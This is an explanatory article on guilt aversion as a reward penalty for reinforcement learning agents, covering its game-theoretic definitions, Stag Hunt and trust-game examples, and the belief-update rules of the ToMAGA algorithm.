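# Guilt aversion as a penalty for reinforcement learning agents that believe they harmed others

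## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the idea of a guilt penalty

Two learning agents are playing a hunting game. If both hunt the stag, they catch it and each earns a large reward. Either agent can also catch a hare alone for a smaller reward. In one round, the first agent hunts the stag while the second catches the hare, so the first earns nothing. From earlier rounds, the second agent had estimated that its partner expected it to hunt the stag. Its training rule therefore subtracts a penalty from its reward for the hare, and the penalty is larger the more the partner expected to earn.

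That deduction is a guilt penalty, a term that comes off an agent's reward when the agent believes it has let another agent down:

shaped reward = material payoff − θ × believed let-down

The material payoff is the reward from the game itself. The let-down is the amount by which the other agent's payoff falls short of what that agent expected, or zero if there is no shortfall. The guilt sensitivity, θ, is how much reward the agent loses per unit of let-down. Suppose the agent gets 30 for hunting hare and believes that its partner, who got 0, expected 40. With θ = 1, the penalty is 40 and the shaped reward is −10. With θ = 0.25, the penalty is 10 and the shaped reward is 20. A "belief" here is a probability that the agent stores and updates.

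The idea comes from economics. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) develops a theory of players who dislike letting others down. It uses psychological game theory, in which what a player wants can depend on what the players believe. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to learning agents, in a design called ToMAGA, for "Theory of Mind Agent with Guilt Aversion". In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of agents that take turns choosing between a safe payout and a lottery for both of them. The chooser loses reward whenever the lottery leaves its partner with less than the lottery's average payout. That average stands in for the partner's expectation, so the chooser needs no belief about its partner.

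"Guilt" here means a term in a reward function and does not imply that the agent feels anything. Nguyen and colleagues write of a "feeling of guilt", but in their algorithm this is a negative number added to a score. Even for human players, Battigalli and Dufwenberg say that their guilt formula does not represent a utility that the player "experienced", because a player cannot see what the others believed and may not see exactly how the game ended. They assume only that the player tries to maximize the formula's expected value.

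### Reinforcement learning with several agents

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the designer specifies the agent's goal and leaves the agent to learn how to reach it. Changing the reward is therefore the natural way to change the agent's behaviour.

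Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so many agents learn a value function, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines as the expected sum of rewards from a given state under a given policy. Researchers commonly discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the value is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Some methods estimate these values and pick the action with the highest estimated value. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in small steps toward higher expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, limits the size of each step.

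With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. All the agents act in the same environment, the next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. An ordinary learner treats the other agents as part of the environment. But they are learning too, and the best policy for one agent shifts whenever another agent changes. In self-play, a common training method, agents learn by playing against each other or against copies of themselves.

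There is then no single best policy, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have several equilibria, and some may give every agent a higher reward than others. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make some agent better off without making another worse off. A Nash equilibrium may not be Pareto efficient. In a social dilemma, agents that each pursue their own reward can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another outcome of the same game.

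### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt goes back to a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters are silently tracking a stag when a hare runs past, and each must decide whether to stay at his post or go after the hare. In the two-player version both choose at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues used these payoffs in one of their experiments, with the first number in each cell going to the agent on the left:

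| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switched to hare would drop from 40 to 30. Both hunting hare is one as well, because a lone switch to stag would mean dropping from 20 to 0. Only the stag outcome is Pareto efficient. (There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise, but it is unstable and learners rarely stay there.)

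An agent might hunt hare because it is safe. A hare hunter gets at least 20 whatever its partner does, while a stag hunter may get nothing. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 40p on average and hunting hare yields 30p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 10p. Stag is the better choice only when p is above 2/3. An agent that has no idea what its partner will do, and so sets p at 1/2, expects 20 from stag and 25 from hare.

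Game theorists call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses a test from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which multiplies the amounts the two players would each lose by abandoning an equilibrium alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 10 × 10 = 100 for stag and 20 × 20 = 400 for hare.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. Players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the difficulty is in reaching it.

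### Why ordinary learners tend to settle on hare

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a simple model to explain why agents tend to settle on hunting hare. Each agent starts with an estimate of the probability that its partner will hunt stag and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. It then raises or lowers its estimate after seeing what its partner did. With the payoffs above, two agents that both start above 2/3 will hunt stag, see each other do it, and raise their estimates. Two that both start below 2/3 will hunt hare and lower their estimates further. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium make up its basin of attraction, and here the basin for hare is larger than the one for stag.

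The same threshold applies to policy-gradient learners, even though they need not store any belief about their partner. Let q be the partner's current probability of hunting stag. If an agent slightly raises its own probability of hunting stag, its expected payoff changes at the rate 40q − (20 + 10q), which is 30q − 20. This rate is negative whenever q is below 2/3, so two agents that both start below 2/3 end up hunting hare. If the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, this happens in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. The chance that both end up hunting stag is therefore at most 5/9. A theorem in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) implies the same upper bound for these payoffs.

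The ceiling overstates how often agents reach stag, because many pairs with one hopeful and one doubtful agent also end at hare. If both agents adjust their probabilities directly, at equal speed and without noise, they reach stag only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 4/3. This is true of 2/9 of the possible starts, or about 22%.

Experiments with somewhat different payoffs gave similar results. Tang and colleagues ran PPO on a Stag Hunt that paid 4 for a joint stag, 3 for a lone hare and 1 for two hares, and varied the loss for an abandoned stag hunter from 5 to 100. The agents rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the loss grew. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) started ordinary policy gradient from each point of a 21 × 21 grid of initial policies, and 27% of those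 points led to stag.

This tendency depends on the payoffs and the learner. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), where the payoffs put the threshold at one half instead of two thirds, the baseline pairs all converged on stag, though some other pairings settled on hare. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports a Stag Hunt in which strongly risk-averse learners settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while less risk-averse learners settled on stag, with returns of about 60. Convergence on stag is therefore evidence that a method helps only if ordinary learners mostly fail to reach stag in the same game, with the same payoffs and starting points.

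### Changing the reward

Reward shaping means adding a designed term to the reward to change what an agent learns. A well-known variety, potential-based shaping, can guide learning without changing the optimal policies, under certain conditions. Social terms are usually meant to change which behaviour earns the most reward, so a designer who uses one has decided that the game's own payoffs are a poor guide to how agents should behave.

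A simple case is the prosocial agent of Peysakhovich and Lerer, whose reward is half its own payoff plus half its partner's. In the Stag Hunt above, this agent still scores 40 when both hunt stag and 20 when both hunt hare, but it scores 15 whenever one hunts stag and the other hare. It therefore scores higher than a selfish agent when its partner abandons it, and lower when it abandons its partner. The threshold for hunting stag falls from 2/3 to 1/6, so a prosocial agent hunts stag unless it is fairly sure that its partner won't. In their two-player experiments, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial.

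Designers have also tried other social terms, such as inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. Mehta and Shah point out that researchers usually justify the form of such a term carefully but pick its size by hand or by trying a range of values. The guilt sensitivity θ raises the same problem. The penalty has almost no effect if θ is near zero, while a very high θ means the material payoffs hardly count in any round where the agent believes it has let its partner down.

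### What the other agent was expecting

A prosocial agent only needs to see its partner's payoff, but a guilt-averse agent must also estimate what the partner expected to receive, because no game displays that expectation.

*Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) illustrates this with a traveller who takes a taxi from a foreign airport. Her utility is the money she keeps minus θ times the amount by which her tip falls short of what the driver expects. Each unit she withholds below that level adds 1 to her utility and subtracts θ, so if θ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. The same small tip may therefore trouble her in one country but not in another, even though she and the driver end up with the same money in both. In traditional game theory, where utility depends only on how the game ends, her belief about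 what the driver expects would not affect her best choice.

In economics, a first-order belief is what an agent believes another agent will do, such as "my partner will probably hunt stag". A second-order belief is what an agent believes another agent expects it to do, such as "my partner thinks I will probably hunt stag". An agent that holds either kind has a theory of mind, in the technical sense of a model of what others believe, want and will do.

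First-order beliefs are enough for choosing well in the plain Stag Hunt, as the 2/3 threshold shows, but guilt requires second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what the partner believes. Suppose an agent with θ = 0.5 catches the hare while its partner hunts stag, so that the material payoffs are 30 and 0. If the agent believes its partner was 90% sure of a joint hunt, then it believes the partner expected 0.9 × 40 = 36. This believed expectation is written φ. The let-down is 36, the penalty is 18 and the shaped reward is 12. Suppose instead that the partner was only trying out the stag at random, as learning agents do, and the agent believes its partner gave a joint hunt a 10% chance. Then φ is 4, the penalty is 2 and the shaped reward is 28. The actions and material payoffs are the same in both cases, so the difference in shaped reward comes entirely from the second-order belief.

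How well the penalty works therefore depends on how well the agent forms its beliefs, so it can be wrong in a way that a prosocial reward cannot. An agent that underestimates what its partner expects will abandon that partner with little penalty, and one that overestimates it will be penalized for disappointments that never happened.

In the original 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues number beliefs one order lower than the economists do. Their "zero-order" belief is a first-order belief in the sense used above, and their "first-order" belief is a second-order one.

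Researchers use equilibrium theory to work out which outcomes a guilt penalty can make stable, and training experiments to test whether learning agents reach them. They also test the same idea in experiments on people, simulations of evolving populations and trials with language-model agents.

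## How game theory defines guilt

Economists modeled guilt mathematically well before anyone gave a learning agent a guilt penalty. They drew on psychological game theory and on psychologists' account of what makes people feel guilty.

### Psychological games

*Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) pioneered games in which utility can depend on beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote its opening example, in which only one player moves. She can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes either gift, but she enjoys surprising him, so she wants to send whichever he thinks less likely. In equilibrium he anticipates her choice correctly, so if she settles on flowers, he expects flowers and she would rather send chocolates. The same reasoning rules out settling on chocolates, so the only equilibrium is for her to pick at random with equal odds.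 In a traditional finite game with a single active player, some definite choice is always an equilibrium, because she can pick the ending she likes best. No change to the payoffs could therefore turn the gift problem into a traditional game.

In the 1989 framework, utility could depend only on the player's own beliefs, and only on those held before play began. *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) argues that this is too narrow for guilt. Guilt depends on what someone else expected, and a player may learn about that during the game.

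Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a trust game. Ann can stay out, in which case she and Bob get 1 each, or she can trust Bob. If she trusts him, he either shares, which gives them 2 each, or keeps everything, which gives him 4 and her nothing. Bob's guilt sensitivity θ is 2.5, so his utility from keeping the money is 4 − 2.5φ, where φ is his estimate of the payoff Ann was expecting. Sharing gives him 2, so he shares if φ is above 0.8. Suppose Bob knows that Ann cares only about money. She could have had 1 by staying out, so if she trusts him, she must expect at least 1. Once Bob sees her choice, he can infer that φ is at least 1, so he shares. Ann can predict this, so she trusts him. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this reasoning psychological forward induction. It works only if Bob revises φ after seeing what Ann did.

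They also show that Bob makes the same choice whether the formula contains Ann's actual expectation or his estimate of it. He doesn't know her actual expectation, so he has to average over what it might be.

### What the economists took from psychology

In *Guilt*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton (1994) reviewed research on the emotion to assess the view that guilt happens between people as much as inside them. Battigalli and Dufwenberg take from this article the idea that guilt typically comes from "the infliction of harm, loss, or distress on a relationship partner". They also take the idea that people who would feel guilty about failing someone's expectations change their behaviour beforehand to avoid the feeling. The prospect of guilt can therefore determine a player's choice even if the player never feels guilty.

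The formal definition of guilt is narrower than the psychological one. It measures harm only relative to what the victim expected, so a victim who expected to lose everything is not let down when that happens.

### Simple guilt

*Guilt in Games* builds the penalty in steps. Before play starts, player j has a plan and some beliefs about what everyone else will do. Together these give j an expected payoff, and the let-down is measured against it:

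D_j = max(0, j's expected payoff − j's actual payoff)

Some of that shortfall may be bad luck or a third player's doing. To find the part due to player i, hold fixed what chance and all the other players did, and work out how small i could have made the let-down by choosing differently. Player i answers only for the excess:

G_ij = D_j − the smallest D_j that i could have brought about

Player i then tries to maximize the expected value of

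u_i = i's material payoff − θ_ij × G_ij

When there are several other players, there is one such deduction for each, and player i can be more sensitive toward one than toward another. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call this simple guilt.

Suppose Bob expected 10 and got 3, so his let-down is 7. Given how the chance events turned out, Ann could have gotten him at most 6, which would still have left him 4 short. Ann therefore caused only 3 of the 7, and with θ = 0.5 she loses 1.5 instead of the 3.5 she would lose if the whole let-down counted.

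Subtracting the unavoidable part does not change what Ann chooses. The 4 units depend on Bob's expectation and on what chance and the others did, so they are the same whichever action she picks. Leaving them out raises the utility of all her options by the same amount, here 2. Ann usually has to choose before she knows what chance and the others have done, but the amount is equal across her options in every possible case, so the ranking of their average utilities does not change either. Battigalli and Dufwenberg subtract the unavoidable part on conceptual grounds, because a player "cannot be 'guilty' for others' behavior". They also need G for their other definition of guilt. In the Stag Hunt, D and G are always equal, because an agent that hunts stag gives its partner the highest payoff possible given the partner's choice, so no part of any let-down is unavoidable.

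Battigalli and Dufwenberg solve games with these utilities by adapting sequential equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium for games that unfold over time. Each player's strategy must be the best available at every point where that player might have to move. All beliefs must also be correct, including beliefs about beliefs, so in equilibrium a guilt-averse player knows exactly what the others were expecting. Players in such an equilibrium never change their minds about one another's beliefs, whatever happens in the game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg called this consequence "disturbing" when they presented the work in January 2007, and they recommended exploring other solution concepts, including ones that allow forward induction.

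### Guilt from blame

Ann feels simple guilt about letting Bob down even if he never finds out that she did it, whereas guilt from blame depends on what he concludes about her. When the game begins, Ann expects to let Bob down by some amount, given her plan and her beliefs. Once the game is over, Bob estimates that amount from whatever he has seen, and Ann loses θ times his estimate. To choose well, she must predict what he will infer about what she believed he was expecting, which takes beliefs up to the fourth order.

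In a two-player game with simultaneous moves and no element of chance, simple guilt and guilt from blame lead to the same pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomizes). This is because Bob can tell from his own payoff how much Ann let him down, and Ann knows that he can.

With a third player this is no longer true. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's first example, Cleo has $2 and no move to make, while Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal from her. A lone thief gets the $2, and two thieves get $1 each. The payoffs are in the order Ann, Bob, Cleo:

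| | Bob abstains | Bob steals |
|---|---|---|
| Ann abstains | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Ann steals | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Suppose both have θ = 1.5 toward Cleo and everyone expects neither to steal, so Cleo expects to keep her $2. With simple guilt, one who stole alone would gain 2 and lose 1.5 × 2 = 3, so neither steals.

Guilt from blame deters theft less than simple guilt does, because Cleo finds that she has nothing but cannot tell who took the money. (In a sequential equilibrium she treats a double theft as infinitely less likely than a single one.) If she suspects Ann and Bob equally, she blames the thief for only half of the $2. The penalty is then 1.5, and the thief comes out 0.5 ahead. If she is instead 80% sure that it was Ann, Bob's penalty for stealing is only 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. However Cleo divides her suspicion, at least one of the two faces a suspicion of 50% or less, and that player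 will abstain only if θ is at least 2, whereas under simple guilt any θ above 1 deters both.

A player whose choice is hidden can sometimes escape blame altogether. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg change a trust game so that Ann has a one-in-six chance of getting nothing even when Bob shares. She does not learn what he did if she gets nothing. If Bob believes she was certain he would share, he can keep the money and expect her to attribute her loss to bad luck, so he avoids blame however large θ is. With simple guilt, a high enough θ would still make him share. When Ann can see Bob's choice, guilt from blame again works much like simple guilt.

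Fear of blame can also stop a player from helping. *Guilt in Games* gives an example in which Ann learns whether conditions are good or bad, with equal odds, and then chooses to go in or out. Going out gives Bob 2. Going in gives him 8 in good conditions and 0 in bad ones. Ann earns nothing in any case. If everyone expects her always to go in, Bob expects 4. With simple guilt, she would go out in bad conditions, because Bob would then get 2 less than he expected instead of 4 less. With guilt from blame, there is an equilibrium in which she goes in whatever the conditions. If Bob unexpectedly received 2, he might conclude that Ann had planned to go out in *good* conditions and go in when they were bad. He would then blame her for 2 units, compared with 1 if he had received nothing. The equilibrium depends on Bob interpreting an unexpected payment in the worst possible way. The definition permits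 this because it puts few limits on what players may believe after a move that nobody expected.

### Which equilibria guilt removes and which it adds

In the theft game, it is also an equilibrium for both thieves to steal, however guilt-averse they are. If Cleo expects both to steal, she expects to end up with nothing, so she is not let down when she does. A thief who abstained would give up $1, and Cleo would still have nothing.

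This is a case of a general result, which Battigalli and Dufwenberg label Observation 2. In any simultaneous-move game without chance, every pure equilibrium of the material game remains an equilibrium when players are averse to simple guilt or to guilt from blame, however sensitive they are to it. In such an equilibrium, all players get exactly what they expected. A player who deviates cannot gain materially and may let somebody down, so guilt can only add to the reasons not to deviate. Both agents hunting hare is an equilibrium of this kind, so a guilt penalty with correct beliefs cannot remove it.

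The result fails when players take turns. In one of their examples, Ann can stop at once, which gives her 1 and Bob 2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives her 0 and him 2, or continue too. Ann then chooses between sharing, which gives them 3 each, and grabbing, which gives her 6 and him nothing. If both players care only about money, Ann would grab, so Bob would stop before she could, and Ann therefore stops at once. With simple guilt, Bob began the game expecting 2, so grabbing would leave him 2 short and give Ann a utility of 6 − 2θ. If θ is above 1.5, she prefers to share. Both players can then safely continue, so stopping at once is no longer an equilibrium. With guilt from blame, stopping at once remains an equilibrium. Bob blames Ann for what she intended when she continued, and her final move doesn't change that, so she has no reason to share.

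Guilt can also add equilibria. In Observation 3, an outcome is materially efficient if every other outcome would leave at least one player with less money. For any such outcome in a game without chance moves, some equilibrium leads to it if all the players are sensitive enough to simple guilt. The sensitivity needed depends on how much a player could gain from some other outcome, relative to what another player would lose.

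In their 2007 presentation, Battigalli and Dufwenberg analysed a public-goods game that illustrates both observations. Each of four players can put dollars into a common fund, and every dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each player. Withholding a dollar saves a player 50 cents and leaves each of the other three 50 cents short, so the guilt from withholding it is 1.5θ. If θ is below 1/3, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. If θ is 1/3 or more, *every* pattern of contributions is an equilibrium. All four might give everything they have, all might give nothing, or only one might give. Players don't give less than the others expect because they would feel guilty, and they don't give more because they would lose money. Observation 3 therefore shows that guilt-averse players can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation.

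Guilt from blame makes full contribution harder to sustain in this game. When a dollar is missing, each player can suspect any of the three others, and all four contribute in equilibrium only if θ is at least 1.

### A safe payment against a better gamble

When chance affects the outcome, guilt aversion can harm the person it is supposed to protect. In the last example in *Guilt in Games*, Ann chooses between a safe and a risky action that affect only Bob's payoff. The safe action gives him 5, and the risky one gives him 0 or 12 with equal probability, an average of 6. If Ann has no guilt aversion, she can choose the risky action in equilibrium, which is better for Bob on average.

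Suppose that everyone expects her to take the risk, so that Bob expects 6. His possible let-downs are these:

| Ann's action | Let-down in the bad case | Let-down in the good case | Average let-down | Average part due to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Battigalli and Dufwenberg compare the average let-downs. When Bob expects the risky action, Ann's guilt penalty is 3θ for taking it and θ for the safe one. She therefore switches to the safe action for any θ above zero, so the risky action cannot be an equilibrium. Counting only the part of the let-down due to her, the penalties are 2.5θ and 0.5θ. The difference is still 2θ, as it must be if the unavoidable part doesn't affect her choice. When Bob expects the safe action, he expects 5, so the safe action causes no let-down and the risky one causes an average let-down of 2.5. The safe action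 is therefore an equilibrium, and Bob gets 5 instead of an average of 6.

This happens because Ann is penalized when Bob gets less than he expects but gets no credit when he gets more. When Bob expects 6, giving him 12 is worth no more to Ann than giving him 6. She would take the gamble only if it paid her at least 2θ more than the safe action. Mehta and Shah's agents, which choose between a safe payout and a lottery for two, have the same incentive to be cautious on a partner's behalf.

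### When players do not know each other's guilt sensitivity

The theory so far assumes that every player knows every other player's θ, an assumption Battigalli and Dufwenberg themselves call "clearly farfetched". *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni, 2016) drops this assumption in the trust game described above, where staying out gives each player 1, sharing gives each player 2, and keeping gives Bob 4 and Ann nothing.

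Bob's utility from keeping the money is 4 − θφ, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt and φ is how much he thinks Ann expected to receive. He shares if θφ is above 2. Ann never expects more than 2, so Bob always keeps the money if θ is below 1. If he knows that Ann cares only about money, then φ is at least 1 once she has trusted him, so he always shares if θ is above 2. Between 1 and 2, his choice depends on how much he thinks she expected, so two people with the same guilt sensitivity may behave differently.

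In the simplest version of the model, Bob's θ is either below 1 or above 2, and Ann doesn't know which. She trusts him if she thinks the high value is more likely. When θ can take any value in a wider range, the equilibria with some trust are similar. Ann is more willing to trust Bob the more guilt-averse she thinks he is, and she trusts him once her confidence passes a cutoff.

There is also always an equilibrium without trust. If nobody ever trusts, Bob can treat an act of trust as a slip by someone who expected nothing back. He then has no reason to feel guilty about keeping the money, so Ann is right to stay out. Attanasi and colleagues present this as an instance of Observation 2, which they state for all games without chance moves. The game in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue is a counterexample to that general claim, but their conclusion about the trust game is correct.

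If Ann is guilt-averse too, she may trust Bob to avoid disappointing him, even when she is sure that he will keep all the money. Suppose Bob plans to keep it and thinks that Ann will trust him with probability q. His expected payoff is 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. If she stays out, he gets only 1, so she lets him down by 3q.

Attanasi and colleagues prove that there can be an equilibrium in which every Ann with a high θ trusts and every Bob keeps the money, including the Bobs with a high θ. Ann expected nothing, so a guilt-averse Bob can keep all of it without letting her down. The proof requires that the high value of θ is above 1 and that Ann's average estimate of the probability Bob assigns to her being guilt-averse is above one-third. If both players may be guilt-averse, Ann's trust is no longer good evidence that she expected Bob to share, so the forward-induction argument fails.

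### What the later survey changes

In their 2022 *Journal of Economic Literature* survey of belief-dependent motivation, Battigalli and Dufwenberg keep the 2007 theory but simplify the formula. They replace G with the whole let-down D, because players make the same choices either way. This gives the penalty in the hunting example.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also concede that the theory may go wrong when people expect too much. Under the formula, the traveller in the taxi example would hand over all the money in her wallet if the driver expected it and her θ was above 1. They suggest that a real traveller might find the driver obnoxious and enjoy giving nothing. To keep the 2007 model simple, they did not account for whether expectations are reasonable. People who feel guilty also often try to make up for what they did, but the model treats guilt only as a penalty that players try to avoid.

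The survey separates guilt aversion from reciprocity, the wish to return kindness for kindness. In a trust game, either motive can lead Bob to share. But if he thinks Ann was counting on him to share, guilt aversion makes him more inclined to do so, while reciprocity makes him less inclined, because she has done him less of a favour if she expected a good return. Experimenters can therefore tell the two motives apart, provided they measure beliefs as well as choices.

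Because the penalty depends on expectations, players also have reasons to influence them. If Bob promises to share and Ann believes him, she expects more, so he would feel guiltier about keeping the money. Making the promise can therefore lead him to share. A player can also avoid guilt by keeping the other player's expectations low. Battigalli and Dufwenberg quote an example from Nielsen and Sebald, in which Ann has an exam the morning after Bob's birthday party but could take it two weeks later instead. If Bob knows about the later date, he expects her at the party, and she would feel guilty for missing it. If he doesn't know, he accepts the exam as a good excuse and doesn't expect her to come. Ann therefore has a reason not to tell him about the later date, as long as she is sure he will never find out.

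## How a learning agent estimates that it has let another down

Players in the economists' equilibria know what the others expected, but a learning agent has to estimate it from play. ToMAGA does this with two stored probabilities, which it updates after every episode (one complete run of the game). In the Stag Hunt, its first-order belief b₁ is the probability it assigns to its partner hunting stag. Its second-order belief b₂ is its estimate of the probability its partner assigns to ToMAGA hunting stag.

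The belief model comes from *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), which used it for rock–paper–scissors and other games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The original model tracks single actions, but Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to track whether a whole policy is cooperative.

### One learning step in ToMAGA

After both agents play an episode with their current policies, each receives two labels indicating whether its own policy and its partner's were cooperative. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, the label is the action itself, with stag as the cooperative choice. In a version played on a grid, the label depends on which animal an agent hunted, and an agent that hunted neither is labeled "unknown". The agents' beliefs cover only the cooperative and uncooperative labels, and Nguyen and colleagues give no rule for updating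 them after an "unknown" label.

**Prediction.** The agent also knows the full payoff table, including its partner's payoffs. Write x for the agent's label, y for the partner's, and r₂(x, y) for the partner's payoff. The agent works out how much each choice would earn its partner, given what the partner supposedly believes, and predicts that the partner will take the better one:

partner's value for y = Σₓ b₂(x) × r₂(x, y)

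With b₂ = 0.7, stag is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 to the partner and hare is worth 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27, so the agent predicts that the partner will choose stag. This prediction assumes that the partner cares only about its material payoff, an assumption Nguyen and colleagues state explicitly. A ToMAGA does not know whether its partner is also guilt-averse.

**Confidence.** The agent compares the prediction with the partner's actual label and adjusts a number c between 0 and 1, its confidence in this kind of reasoning:

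c ← (1 − λ)c + λ × [1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong]

Here λ is a learning rate. With λ = 0.2, a confidence of 0.375 rises to 0.5 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.3 after a wrong one.

**Beliefs.** The new confidence then sets how far both beliefs move:

b₁(y) ← (1 − c) × b₁(y) + c × [1 if y is the predicted label, 0 if not]

b₂(x) ← (1 − c) × b₂(x) + c × [1 if x is the agent's own actual label, 0 if not]

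The second rule reflects the idea that the partner has just watched the agent and will now expect more of the same.

**Believed expectation and penalty.** The agent averages its partner's payoff over the four possible outcomes, weighting each by the two beliefs:

φ = Σ b₁(y) × b₂(x) × r₂(x, y)

guilt penalty = −θ × max(0, φ − partner's actual payoff)

Suppose b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.7 when the agent makes this calculation. Then φ = 0.42 × 40 + 0.28 × 30 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.12 × 20 = 27.6. With φ fixed at that figure and θ = 1, the four outcomes give:

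| Outcome | Weight in φ | Partner's payoff | Penalty | Agent's shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 0.42 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Agent stag, partner hare | 0.28 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent hare, partner stag | 0.18 | 0 | 27.6 | 2.4 |
| Both hunt hare | 0.12 | 20 | 7.6 | 12.4 |

**Learning.** In the one-shot game, the agent stores an estimated value V for each action and updates the one it took by temporal-difference learning, which moves an estimate part of the way toward a newer one:

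V(action) ← V(action) + α × [shaped reward + γ × best expected payoff next round − V(action)]

The step size is α. The agent calculates its "best expected payoff next round" from b₁ and its own material payoffs, so this term excludes future guilt. (The printed formula attaches b₁ to the agent's own action, which must be a slip, since b₁ is a belief about the partner.) With b₁ = 0.6, the expected payoff next round is 24 for stag and 26 for hare. If γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and the current value of hare is 30, then after the agent abandons its partner, the new estimate is 2.4 + 0.9 × 26 = 25.8, and the value of hare falls to about 29.6. Without the penalty, the new estimate would have been 53.4 and the value would have risen to about 32.3.

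In longer games, neural networks replace the stored values. One network estimates future reward, another chooses actions, and PPO trains both on the shaped reward. The agent computes the penalty once, after the episode ends and the labels arrive, and uses it in training on every step of that episode.

### What happens to the beliefs over time

De Weerd and colleagues' agents also blend a stored belief with a prediction, but they use the blend only to choose their next action. They then update their stored first-order belief toward the opponent's actual action at rate λ. In ToMAGA's printed rule, the blend replaces the stored belief, so the partner's behaviour affects b₁ only by raising or lowering c.

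The two rules can move a belief in opposite directions. Suppose the agent starts at b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.7, predicts stag, and sees its partner hunt hare. With c = 0.5, ToMAGA's rule raises b₁ to 0.8. De Weerd and colleagues' rule, with λ = 0.5, lowers it to 0.3. If the predictions stay wrong, c shrinks toward zero and ToMAGA's beliefs stop changing, when they should be adjusting to the partner's behavior.

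This may be an error in the write-up. The same rule appears in the conference paper and an earlier workshop paper, but in the workshop paper Nguyen and colleagues call the belief model a special case of ARIMA(0,1,1). That forecasting model is equivalent to exponential smoothing, where each new observation moves the forecast part of the way toward itself. The description fits the 2013 rule but not the printed one, so anyone reimplementing ToMAGA has to choose between the two rules.

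The second-order belief has a different weakness. De Weerd and colleagues point out that their agents assume an opponent learns at the same speed as they do, so the beliefs they attribute to it generally differ from its real ones. This mattered little in rock–paper–scissors, where the agents used the attributed beliefs only to guess the opponent's next move, and a rough belief often gives the right guess. But a guilt penalty depends on the belief's exact value. With b₁ = 0.6, φ equals 8 + 28b₂, so an error of 0.1 in b₂ shifts the penalty for abandoning a stag hunter by 2.8θ.

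### Departures from the economists' definition

In *Guilt in Games*, a player's expectation depends on that player's own plan, which the player knows. With b₂ = 0.9, a partner that planned to hunt stag expected 0.9 × 40 = 36, and a partner that planned to hunt hare expected 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. ToMAGA mixes its own uncertainty about the plan into φ, so with b₁ = 0.6 it gets 33.2 in both cases and underestimates an abandoned stag hunter's let-down by 2.8. The agent could easily avoid this error, because it has the partner's label by the time it computes φ.

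ToMAGA's figure is defensible if the partner really does randomize, hunting stag 60% of the time. In that case, the partner expected 33.2 just before it settled on an action. Learning agents often do have random policies, but a b₁ of 0.6 can just as well describe a partner with a firm plan that the agent doesn't know.

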